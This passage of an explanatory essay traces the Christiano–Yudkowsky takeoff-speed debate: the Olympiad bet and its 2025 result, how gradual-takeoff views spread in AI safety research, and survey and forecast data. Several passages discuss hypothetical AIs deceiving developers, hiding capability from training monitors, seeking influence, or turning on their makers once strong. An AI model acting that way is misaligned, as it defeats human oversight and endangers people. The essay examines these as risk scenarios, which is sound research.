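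Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure after the fact because they made the advance look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. A commenter looked up old predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Users there had given about a 30% chance that a program would beat a top player in 2016, and raised it to 90% after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion. The commenter did not consider the earlier forecast strong evidence of foresight, because DeepMind's head had hinted at a breakthrough before it was made.

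Both explanations of AlphaGo can be true. A laboratory beat the trend by about a decade, and it could do so because the field was small. For takeoff, it matters whether the decisive step towards AGI could be equally neglected. Christiano thought not, because investors would already be competing for it. Yudkowsky doubted that investors were so reliable. He noted that markets were falling over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had read about weeks earlier. Christiano replied that the market had fallen only 1.5% over the weekend, after drifting down 2.5% in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky also observed that the chipmaker TSMC had a lead even though its competitors were investing billions. This is a better argument than Evergrande, but TSMC gained its lead in an industry whose overall progress was steady.

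### GPT-3

Yudkowsky made a similar claim about GPT-3, which could do many tasks that earlier language models could not. In the comments, Matthew Barnett posted a graph of language models' perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English writing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, which Barnett called a discontinuity, "but not a very shocking one".

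Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on AI, answered that the graph measured the wrong thing. On a related measure, Gwern said, a model scoring 0.80 is useful, one scoring 0.90 is largely useless and one scoring 0.95 is a toy, but nobody could tell this from the numbers beforehand. Gwern argued that even OpenAI's researchers could not have predicted in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters and become far more impressive at around 100 billion. Gwern also argued that a trend needs an explanation. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, so the overall line stays straight only if somebody finds a new method in time.

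Scott Alexander illustrated the problem in Astral Codex Ten with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, but which people can measure only vaguely. Although the rate of progress is constant, the year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and called the appeal to smooth curves a shell game, because nobody could say where on the curve the important abilities would appear. Christiano called this "totally bogus" and was willing to predict jobs, revenue or performance on any test Yudkowsky named. He thought GPT-3 had surprised people because they had expected the existing trend to break, and it had continued. Yudkowsky conceded some of this when he and Ngo discussed whether GPT-3 favoured Christiano. He called GPT-3 some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had helped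 develop it, and he considered that view close to Christiano's.

Barnett expected most practical abilities to improve smoothly along with text prediction, though possibly not arithmetic. Another commenter replied that even arithmetic might improve smoothly, but that developers test only a few model sizes. If each new model is a hundred times larger than the last, one can fail at a skill and the next can be fairly good at it, with no model of intermediate size to compare. In early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 language tasks, average scores seemed to rise much faster once models passed ten billion parameters. But contributors may have chosen tasks that small models could not do, which would produce the same pattern.

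Gwern's objection weakens the claim that smooth progress gives useful warning, since people need to know when a particular ability will arrive. It weakens Christiano's economic prediction less, because a company that uses AI for many tasks could benefit gradually even if each ability appeared abruptly, as long as they did not all appear at once.

### The Olympiad bet

The two finally found that they disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Yudkowsky suspected that AI could improve quickly at proving theorems if more people worked on it, and said he would not be surprised if AI succeeded at the Olympiad in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1% chance, and less than 4% by the end of 2025. A commenter mentioned that the Metaculus forecast was about 8% by 2025, and Yudkowsky said his own was at least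 16%.

Christiano then read through ten years of Olympiad problems. He discovered that in some years four correct solutions had been enough for a gold medal, and he raised his estimate. In early 2022, Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the final forecasts, which covered the contests from 2022 to 2025:

| Achievement by an AI built before the contest | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
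|---|---|---|
| Gold medal under contest time limits | Under 8% | Over 16% |
| Solving the hardest problem | Under 4% | No figure given |

The hardest problem would usually be the sixth, but in certain cases it would be the third. A silver or bronze medal would not count, because Christiano thought these much more likely.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold medal would be worth one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor (log₂ 2 = 1). The absence of one would be worth only about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favor, since he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. An observer who had trusted them equally might then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. One commenter thought this was far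 too large a change, given how little time either man had spent on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

He nevertheless said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on the steady growth of models. It would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

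Some readers worried that an AI could win gold without being very intelligent. A former juror for another mathematics competition pointed out that existing algebra programs could probably solve most of the geometry problems. The former juror thought a collection of specialised solvers might have scored 35 points in 2015 without any of the ability needed for the last problem.

### The result and what it says about takeoff

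Google DeepMind's specialised systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024. They solved four problems, but people first had to translate the questions into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced within days of each other that their language models had reached gold-medal standard. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both scored 35 points out of 42, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth, which only six of the 630 human contestants solved completely. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and neither company's model used the internet or other software.

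Yudkowsky had therefore won on the gold medal. According to a comment under his post, Christiano confirmed the result when a prediction market on the bet resolved to yes. The outcome was consistent with Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem. It was also consistent with his guess, made during the original exchange, that an AI good enough for gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems and so leaping past the human contestants. The winners were language models that wrote ordinary proofs, which made the result more relevant to general AI than a victory by specialised solvers would have been.

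The models probably did not make a sudden advance in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. On this scale 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". The five problems that the gold-winning models solved were no harder than ones that AI had already solved:

| AI | Contest | Rating of the hardest problem it solved |
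|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 2024 Olympiad | 40 |
| Google's Deep Think, May 2025 | 2025 American olympiad | 30 |
| Publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of four attempts | 2025 Olympiad | 25 |
| OpenAI's and Google's gold-winning models | 2025 Olympiad | 25 |

The sixth problem had a rating of 50, so the contest had no problems between those already within the models' reach and one far beyond it. Epoch AI thought the models' main achievement was reliability. Each model had one chance to submit its answers and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a field where software cannot automatically check ordinary written proofs.

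Christiano had warned in 2022 that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extend, and his prediction of smooth progress applied to fields where many people were already competing. He was also testing his intuition about a subject he had never worked in, and theorem proving mattered little to the economy. These caveats are more credible because he published them before he lost. They also point to a similarity between the Olympiad and AlphaGo, since in both cases large laboratories took on a problem that had received little money. But Christiano had called AlphaGo "very unsurprising", whereas the gold medal came sooner than he expected.

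Christiano was wrong about the date. One commenter recalled in 2025 that people had often confused a smooth takeoff with a distant one because Christiano believed in both. Christiano had connected the two himself in 2021, when he told Yudkowsky that his own prediction would have failed if the world were completely transformed by 2025. If AI arrives sooner than expected, world output has less time to double over four years, even if each system is only a little better than the last.

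Mathematical AI has since moved beyond school competitions to open research problems. An OpenAI program had solved two Olympiad problems by early 2022, and AI reached a gold medal about three and a half years later. Christiano had expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. In mathematics, AI moved much faster than his forecasts implied, but the progress still took years and several generations of systems.

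## How slow takeoff spread through safety research, 2018–2022

In 2018 Christiano wrote that lots of people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him about takeoff, and AI Impacts treated the question as open because "many thinkers on the topic disagree with us". By 2022, researchers were choosing projects on the assumption that takeoff would be gradual, often without giving reasons for it. But this change was still incomplete, and it may have begun before Christiano's essay appeared.

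### New reasons to worry about AI

The change first appeared in the reasons people gave for worrying about AI. In *What failure looks like*, from March 2019, Christiano described AI systems that slowly gain influence while pursuing goals that are easy to measure but only roughly match what people want. He assumed this could happen over several years and did not repeat his case for a gradual takeoff, though he thought faster progress would make the problems worse.

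Two months later, Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared the newer arguments with those in Bostrom's book. Bostrom had relied on a sudden jump in capabilities to explain why one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage and why people could not learn to control AI by trial and error. The jump also helped explain why an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on its makers. Christiano and Grace no longer relied on a jump but still feared that AI would pursue the wrong aims. They argued that as such systems spread through the economy, human values might gradually lose their influence on the future. Other researchers worried about dangers that also didn't depend on a jump, such as deliberate misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human values. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed.

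A change in published arguments doesn't prove that anybody changed their mind. One reader thought many people who acted on the older argument had put the chance of a sudden jump below 50% but considered it worth preparing for anyway. Another pointed out that some people had surely worried about misuse in 2010 too, and suggested that the AI safety community had since widened to include them. Adamczewski found it hard to tell which arguments motivated people.

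### Gradual takeoff as a reason for optimism

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively hopeful that people would develop advanced AI safely. They were Christiano, Shah, Hanson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and Adam Gleave, who worked with Shah at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Bergal (2020) reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect a takeoff without a discontinuity.

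Gleave and Hanson gave arguments for this. Gleave thought AI was progressing through many small tricks and a great deal of computing power, not through sudden insights. Well-funded organisations were already spending billions of dollars on computing, so he did not expect a large unused supply to turn up. The one exception he allowed was that if funding dried up for some years, hardware might get far ahead of its use in AI, and progress could jump when funding returned. Hanson appealed to research on innovation in general. In every field, the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations. The best locomotives since about 1800 had likewise improved mostly in small steps.

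Shah's optimism about AI depended on the premise that takeoff would be gradual. He made a very rough guess that there was a 90% chance AI would not cause human extinction, even without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future. His first and weightiest reason, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, was that gradual development would let developers notice and correct problems. In his newsletter, he called gradual takeoff his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers. He put the chance of doom at 70% if takeoff was discontinuous, though he was very unsure of that number. Together, the two figures imply that he gave a discontinuous takeoff at most about one chance in seven, because 70% of one seventh already accounts for the whole 10% risk.

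Christiano's own optimism depended less on slow takeoff. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* opens with a long list of reasons why he was more hopeful than MIRI, which does not include takeoff speed. One reason was that many technical problems look hopeless at first but are solved after ten years of work, so early failures in AI safety research were only weak evidence that the problem was very hard.

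The idea these researchers shared was also looser than Christiano's forecast about economic growth. Shah complained in his interview that people kept saying "slow takeoff" when they meant a gradual one, which might not take long. AI Impacts quoted him as expecting AI twice as capable as a person, then three times, then four. He would have been worried if AI stayed at twice human ability for a few months and somebody then suddenly deployed a system at 10,000 times human ability. He was therefore predicting a continuous takeoff, which need not pass Christiano's doubling test.

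AI Impacts had chosen its interviewees for their optimism, so their agreement is poor evidence about the wider field. Hanson's impression of other people's views is more useful. He still thought many people overestimated the chance of a sudden takeoff, but said that over time "more people have distanced themselves from that scenario". He had watched the field from outside for more than a decade, though as a long-standing critic he may also have been quick to notice people moving toward his view.

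### When opinion moved

In a long *80,000 Hours* podcast interview recorded in about 2019, Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's book very compelling. The institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* noted that such arguments had motivated millions of dollars in donations and many career changes, and that Garfinkel thought they had received too little scrutiny for that level of investment.

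When the podcast published its interview with Garfinkel in 2020, he answered questions online from members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he recalled a strong feeling in the movement a few years earlier that AGI would probably emerge suddenly. Some people had wondered whether students should start a PhD in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before they finished. He was fairly confident that over the previous three years people had, on average, come to give less weight to discontinuous progress and to very early dates for AGI. He conceded that he might be exaggerating the earlier mood.

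Max Daniel, also at the institute, remembered events differently. In the summer of 2017, he had heard staff at important organisations say that the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk" had already been replaced. At a meeting on AI strategy that winter, he did not find sudden takeoff a particularly common view. He thought most people who had considered the question in 2017 still held roughly the same opinions in 2020. Shah said his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's, and wondered whether people around San Francisco had talked about the PhD problem more than people in Europe.

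Both men could be describing their own surroundings accurately. They agreed that new people had become influential, and Daniel accepted that the range of views among the best-known researchers had changed, but they disagreed about whether individual researchers had changed their minds. Daniel dated the first talk of a change to at least six months before Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*.

### What might have caused the change

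Of the possible causes, Christiano's essay has the most direct evidence. Garfinkel said it seemed to have been "pretty influential in shifting views", and several of its first readers said they had changed theirs. When LessWrong later reviewed its posts from 2018, one user wrote that the essay's arguments had significantly changed many people's opinions. But if Daniel's dates are right, the essay strengthened a change that had already started. Christiano had been making similar points in public since at least 2014, so his influence could also have begun before the essay, but that is an inference from the dates.

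Garfinkel found the essay's success puzzling. It presented little new evidence, and he saw no clear reason why somebody could not have written it in the mid-2000s. Either researchers had failed to take good arguments seriously enough for a decade or more, or they had recently been wrong to change their minds. He suspected that people had deferred to one another too much and criticised the older arguments too little in the years after Bostrom's book came out. He also thought people often failed to realise how uncertain and optimistic some prominent researchers were.

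Daniel's main explanation was that younger people, often with machine-learning backgrounds, had entered the field and tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. He named Shah, Gleave and Garfinkel as examples. Shah replied that none of them fitted: he had studied programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed computer systems, and Garfinkel was in international relations. Christiano had a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all chosen to work on machine learning because they already disagreed with MIRI's approach. Daniel accepted the correction, though he still believed that more people with machine-learning backgrounds were arriving. The arrival of new people can therefore explain much of the change in the field's average opinion, but Shah's reply leaves open why those people disagreed with MIRI.

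AI Impacts finished the main work on its study of past technologies in 2020, too late to start the change. The results were not especially reassuring either, since Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought. The group's 2018 collection of arguments is a more likely influence. One LessWrong user who had moved strongly towards a continuous takeoff wanted to nominate the collection for the review alongside Christiano's essay.

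The timing is similar for large language models. OpenAI released GPT-3 only a few weeks before Garfinkel described a change that he dated to the previous three years. Gleave's remark about tricks and computing power shows that some researchers had already noticed AI improving steadily as developers used more hardware. GPT-3 and its successors may have strengthened this impression, but by 2022 people who doubted continuity were also citing abilities that appeared abruptly while developers trained such models.

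Several gradualists also held influential positions. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute and a board member of the research nonprofit Ought. By 2021 he worked at the Alignment Research Center. Cotra, who set out Christiano's position in the 2021 debate, worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. People in such posts can affect what newcomers read, whom they work with and which projects get money. Their influence plausibly helped the idea spread, but Garfinkel, Daniel and Shah did not mention it when they discussed the causes, and nothing in their accounts suggests that funders favoured applicants for their views on takeoff. One participant in a discussion after GPT-3's release believed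 that a substantial fraction of all resources in AI safety still depended on MIRI's arguments for a fast takeoff.

Belief in slow takeoff probably also spread more easily because MIRI did not publish a detailed response to *Takeoff speeds* until late 2021. For more than three years, newcomers could easily find a careful case for gradual takeoff but had to look for the opposing case in writings from before the essay. Shah said in 2019 that MIRI apparently still believed in a fast takeoff, but that he had no clear picture of its reasons. He expected that hearing them would move him somewhat toward MIRI's view. Christiano reported that very few people in machine learning agreed with MIRI's pessimism or understood where it came from, and that most effective altruists who had tried hard to understand it had failed.

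### From an opinion to a working assumption

People were still debating the question in 2020. Ngo examined whether the comparison with evolution supported Christiano's view and ended up slightly less sure that it did. Others had begun to draw further conclusions from the assumption that takeoff would be gradual. Kokotajlo criticised some of them that year for treating normal economic growth as reassuring.

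An online exchange from about the same time shows how the assumption might affect a decision about safety. One participant imagined a company called OpenSoft that has built an AI model the size of a human brain. MIRI warns that the model may be deceiving its developers and may already be able to take over the world. OpenSoft answers that discontinuities are unlikely and that nobody has yet seen huge profits or smaller disasters from AI. It therefore expects any failure to be a harmless warning, and it releases the model. The other participant, who expected a gradual takeoff, thought this scenario quite likely and said they would probably make similar arguments, based mainly on how little difference each earlier tenfold increase in scale had made. The first participant found this worrying because developers would then be deciding whether to release a particular system based on a belief about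 the usual pattern of progress.

Researchers who agreed with the arguments for gradual takeoff did not always change how they pictured the future. In April 2022, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that he had been "mostly persuaded" for some time, but had noticed only a few days earlier how much he still assumed a fast takeoff whenever he imagined AGI being built.

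Shlegeris explained why takeoff speed mattered for his work. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who are already worried about it will do most of the research on controlling AI, and they need to solve the technical problem. In a slow takeoff, companies run into many parts of the problem while building weaker systems, and they assign far more people to it. Researchers who start early should try to predict which parts the companies will neglect.

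This changed what Shlegeris thought of existing research. Christiano had proposed iterated distillation and amplification, a method that uses AI systems to help people judge and train stronger ones. He and others had also proposed having two AIs debate while a person judges. Shlegeris had once thought nobody outside the field would have invented these techniques. He now expected companies to use simple versions anyway, since anybody with a good question-answering system would naturally use it to check the next one. He came to see the proposals mainly as attempts to work out how far such obvious methods could go.

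In the post, Shlegeris treated slow takeoff as a view that he and many readers already held, and asked what followed from it instead of arguing for it. This is the clearest case of researchers moving from arguing for slow takeoff to assuming it, but his admission also suggests that in 2019 or 2020 fewer people were working as though Christiano was right than agreed with him.

Slow takeoff, at first an assumption, later became a goal. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* set out the case for this view, which its writers associated with OpenAI. They argued that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one and more likely if AGI comes early. They also thought that safety researchers benefit more from time during takeoff than from time before it, so it could make sense to give up some of the time before takeoff to get more during it. This argument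 gives a company that accepts it a reason to develop AI sooner, which would be harmful if takeoff turned out to be sudden.

### Continuing dissent

In about 2021, an essay on the blind spots of effective altruists said that machine-learning researchers had "later overturned" Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a single self-improving AI. A reader objected that many people still held that view. The reader's impression was that gradual takeoff had gone from a minority to a majority position on LessWrong, mainly because of Christiano, but that the majority was not overwhelming. The reader did not know what alignment researchers in particular thought. The essay's author had a similar impression and agreed to write "disputed" instead.

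Yudkowsky restated his pessimism in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit responded the same month in *Continuity Assumptions*. He counted 13 items on the list in which an abrupt change was either the whole point or a large part of what made the problem deadly. Kulveit expected continuity, but he did not think the argument was over. He called the question of continuity one of the main sources of disagreement about AI safety. He thought people's intuitions about it came from a lifetime of scientific and mathematical training, so single pieces of evidence hardly changed those intuitions. He noted that years of discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky had brought their views very little closer.

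Kulveit thought continuous progress helps because it guarantees intermediate systems. At some point a model will have deceptive tendencies but be clumsy about them, rather than going from very bad at deception to defeating everyone in a single training step. A developer who regularly tests the model on tasks that reward deception could catch it at that stage, and researchers could then study it, try out remedies and convince doubters. He did not think this made AI safe, because people might control each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

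Several commenters doubted that in-between systems would help so much. One imagined a new learning algorithm that takes a day to reach the level of a preschool child and another day to become superintelligent. Kulveit replied that sensible developers would monitor the training and stop it at around human level, perhaps because a smaller disaster had already frightened them. Someone else objected that a model might pretend to have stopped improving at that level until it was far stronger. Kulveit's disagreement with the sceptics is then a practical one, because a smooth rise gives developers a chance to stop only if their measurements reflect the model's real ability and they act on them in time.

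The commenter who had imagined the two-day training run also disputed Kulveit's reading of *AGI Ruin*, arguing that however smoothly AI improves, it will at some point become able to kill everyone and at another point become able to help its owners stop anybody else from building a dangerous AI. The commenter took Yudkowsky to mean that the first point comes before the second, which could also be true in a gradual takeoff. The commenter added that developers must train and test an AI where it cannot kill everyone and then use it where it can, and that this change of circumstances remains however small the last improvement was. Kulveit answered that people might instead keep the world in a state where no single AI ever has such power. The commenter wanted the same outcome but doubted it was realistic, because defences against plagues, hacking, propaganda and much else would have to be ready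 before an uncontrolled AI could attack.

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* includes a reply to Yudkowsky's stronger claim that a gradual approach to superintelligence has little or no value, because people must still prevent a takeover on the first try. According to the reply, humans would first have to control an AI slightly weaker than AGI, then use its help to control AGI, and then use both to control something stronger. The commenter who debated Kulveit expected this sequence to take a year or two, which they thought was too short to find and apply difficult solutions. They also thought competition would prevent companies from pausing.

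## What surveys and forecasts show about acceptance

Garfinkel and Daniel relied on memory when they disagreed about whether safety researchers had changed their minds. Surveys and forecasts provide some numbers, but most of the questions were about closely related topics rather than takeoff speed itself.

### Safety researchers in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) is the nearest thing to a poll of the safety community. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 (56%) replied.

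The respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe involving AI had already happened, meaning that humanity had died out or permanently lost most of its potential. They then divided 100% among six explanations for it. They did not estimate how likely a sudden takeoff was.

| Explanation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
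| Influence-seeking AIs | Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and people permanently lose control to them |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people lose some influence over the future |
| War | AI helps to cause or worsen a catastrophic war between people |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe |
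| Other | Anything else |

The survey's "Superintelligence" scenario is the sudden takeoff that many readers remember from Bostrom's book. The scenarios about influence-seeking AIs and easy-to-measure goals come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, so they are the closest the survey has to gradual scenarios.

On average, respondents gave each of the five named scenarios between 15% and 18%, and gave "other" 25%. Christiano's two scenarios together received between 30% and 36%, about twice as much as sudden superintelligence. A quarter of respondents gave sudden superintelligence 5% or less, a quarter gave it 20% or more, and at least one gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence in their answers at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

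The share of risk a researcher assigns to a sudden takeoff can differ from the probability they give it. Suppose a researcher thinks a sudden takeoff is five times as likely to end in catastrophe as a gradual one, and counts all catastrophes from a sudden takeoff under "Superintelligence". If they assign that scenario 15% of the risk, the implied chance of a sudden takeoff is about 3%. If they think both kinds of takeoff are equally dangerous, it is 15%. The probability could also be higher, because a sudden takeoff might cause a catastrophe through war or misuse, which the survey counted separately.

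In a more direct measure of whether people changed their minds, 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. This fits Garfinkel's memory better than Daniel's. Daniel thought that opinions had changed little between 2017 and 2020, and he could still be right, because some respondents may have changed their minds before 2017.

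Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents might still believe in a fast takeoff but have come to think that other disasters would happen first. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Since the shares must add up to 100%, a respondent who gives a share to a new scenario has to reduce the shares of the old ones.

### Forecasters and readers after the 2021 debate

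Metaculus users have been forecasting the outcome of Christiano's doubling test since March 2018, when the question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval...* (Metaculus, 2018) opened. In April 2022 Astral Codex Ten reported that they gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance, down about four points since the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano's own estimate was similar, as he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

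By April 2025 the forecast had fallen to 57%, with 221 forecasters and a central range of 40% to 65%, and it was still 57% in October. A companion question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete...* (Metaculus, 2022), covers Christiano's similar prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. In September 2025, 45 forecasters gave it a 61% chance. Both forecasts favour Christiano's predictions, but neither is far from even odds.

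The 57% is also hard to interpret. In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* (WilliamKiely, 2020), 92 forecasters gave a chance of only 43%. A doubling within one year would also count as a doubling within four, so the 43% should include both fast and slow takeoffs, and the chance of a slow takeoff alone should not be higher. The forecasters on the two questions are not all the same people, so they may disagree. Otherwise, those answering Christiano's question must be thinking about which doubling would come first if both happened, or allowing for doublings after 2050.

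The fall from 69% to 57% also does not show that forecasters had come to expect a sudden jump in AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* used this Metaculus question as its example of a test that AI could fail even while developing slowly. Forecasters who accepted that argument would lower their estimate without changing their minds about AI progress. In one online discussion, a participant who had put the chance of a hard takeoff at 70% raised it to about 85% under Christiano's definition.

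Readers of the debate, like the forecasters, moved toward Yudkowsky's view. Rafael Harth, a LessWrong user, asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (Christiano's view) to 9 (Yudkowsky's) before and after reading the transcript. Among the 35 who answered, the median moved from 5 to 7 and the average from 5.2 to about 6.1.

The typical respondent began exactly in the middle of the scale, even though gradual takeoff was supposedly the prevailing view by then. A single long transcript then moved the median two points towards a fast takeoff. At least in this group, belief in a gradual takeoff was not widespread or firmly held.

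The respondents were few and self-selected. One commenter under Yudkowsky's transcript wondered how the results were affected by respondents having finished the third post in a series of MIRI conversations and then read the comments. Another reader would have been surprised by a shift towards Christiano, who had made almost no arguments because he had joined the chat to find a bet. A third thought that people predictably move towards whatever case they have just read, because they do not allow in advance for arguments they haven't heard. Several of the first readers of Christiano's essay had moved towards him in 2018, so these shifts may partly reflect whose case people had read most recently.

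### Machine-learning researchers

Larger surveys cover people who build AI rather than people who study its risks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached a high level of general ability. This result doesn't favour either side, because takeoffs of two days and twenty years would both fit it.

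AI Impacts asked more specific questions in surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 survey went to 1,634 experts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 per response and received 2,778, a 15% response rate. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so at most a few hundred people answered each question about takeoff.

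These questions are based on the concept of "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One was whether respondents agreed with the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The others were about what the world would be like two years and 30 years after high-level machine intelligence arrived.

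| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Progress has become explosive after 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Progress has become explosive after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans after 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI is vastly better than humans after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
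| Number who answered each question | 213–232 | 339–386 | 281–299 |

The answers hardly changed in seven years, although safety researchers supposedly moved towards a gradual takeoff during that time. They did not change even between 2022 and 2023, when the date by which respondents to the same surveys gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

Researchers disagreed widely, even though the medians were steady. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) sorts the 2016 answers about the intelligence explosion into five bands of probability, and no band contains more than 26% of respondents. A median near even odds therefore doesn't mean that most researchers thought the odds were even.

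Christiano's forecast was about how much AI would change the world before it became better than people at everything. The survey questions did not cover that period, so the 10% and 20% figures do not support his forecast. Most respondents thought a very rapid change after human-level AI was unlikely, while Christiano expected only months between AI that was better than people at everything and a singularity. His answers to these questions would therefore be well above the typical machine-learning researcher's.

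The wording of such questions can also change the answers by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two questions sound similar. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part, complained to Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the scenarios did not make clear what the imagined AI could do or when. Grace replied that it was still important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned about existential risk.

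### Why machine-learning researchers cannot stand in for the safety community

AI Impacts chose people who had published AI research, many of whom had no professional reason to study takeoff. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried about a catastrophe. Clarke and colleagues mostly chose people who worked at organisations devoted to AI safety or governance. Those researchers were far more likely to have read Bostrom and Christiano, but many had probably entered the field because they found some argument for AI risk convincing.

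The two groups can therefore hold different opinions and change them independently, so the steady answers in AI Impacts' surveys are not evidence against a shift among safety researchers. But they count slightly against Daniel's suggestion that the shift came from people with machine-learning backgrounds, because machine-learning researchers as a whole gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about even odds.

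Even among people who build AI, opinion on how it will progress depends on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. They found seven through publications, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seventeen described AI progressing gradually from a programming assistant to an independent researcher. Most of those at the leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new ideas.

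The academics were also more sceptical that growth would become explosive. So those who expected the smoothest path generally took an intelligence explosion most seriously, as one would expect if a takeoff can be both continuous and very fast. A survey that offered only "slow" and "fast" would have had no option that matched their view. However, the sample is tiny, and an AI model sorted the interviews into the categories used to compare paths.

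### How much agreement the numbers support

The best evidence that safety researchers changed their views is that 69% of survey respondents had lowered their estimate for sudden superintelligence. That is about 52 people if all 75 respondents answered the question. Another 60 people were invited but did not reply, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 39%, if none of those 60 had lowered their estimate, to 83%, if all of them had. A majority probably had, unless the people who replied were very unusual, but even 83% would not be near-unanimity.

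The remaining figures cannot be combined because each answers a different question. Clarke and colleagues asked how a catastrophe had come about, Metaculus asks about the order of two economic doublings, and Harth asked readers which of two people they agreed with. AI Impacts asked about a tenfold acceleration of technology in general, while METR, in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asked experts and professional-level forecasters about a more than threefold acceleration of AI progress. Somebody could consistently expect smooth progress in AI, a failed doubling test and a tenfold acceleration within five years. That person would look like a gradualist in some of these results and an opponent of gradualism in others.

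The numbers fit the LessWrong reader's impression that gradual takeoff had become the majority view, though not by an overwhelming margin. They do not support the stronger claim that the field had reached a consensus. In early 2022, when Shlegeris was already treating slow takeoff as a premise, the forecast on the question closest to Christiano's own prediction was only 69%.

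## Davidson's 2023 model of a continuous takeoff

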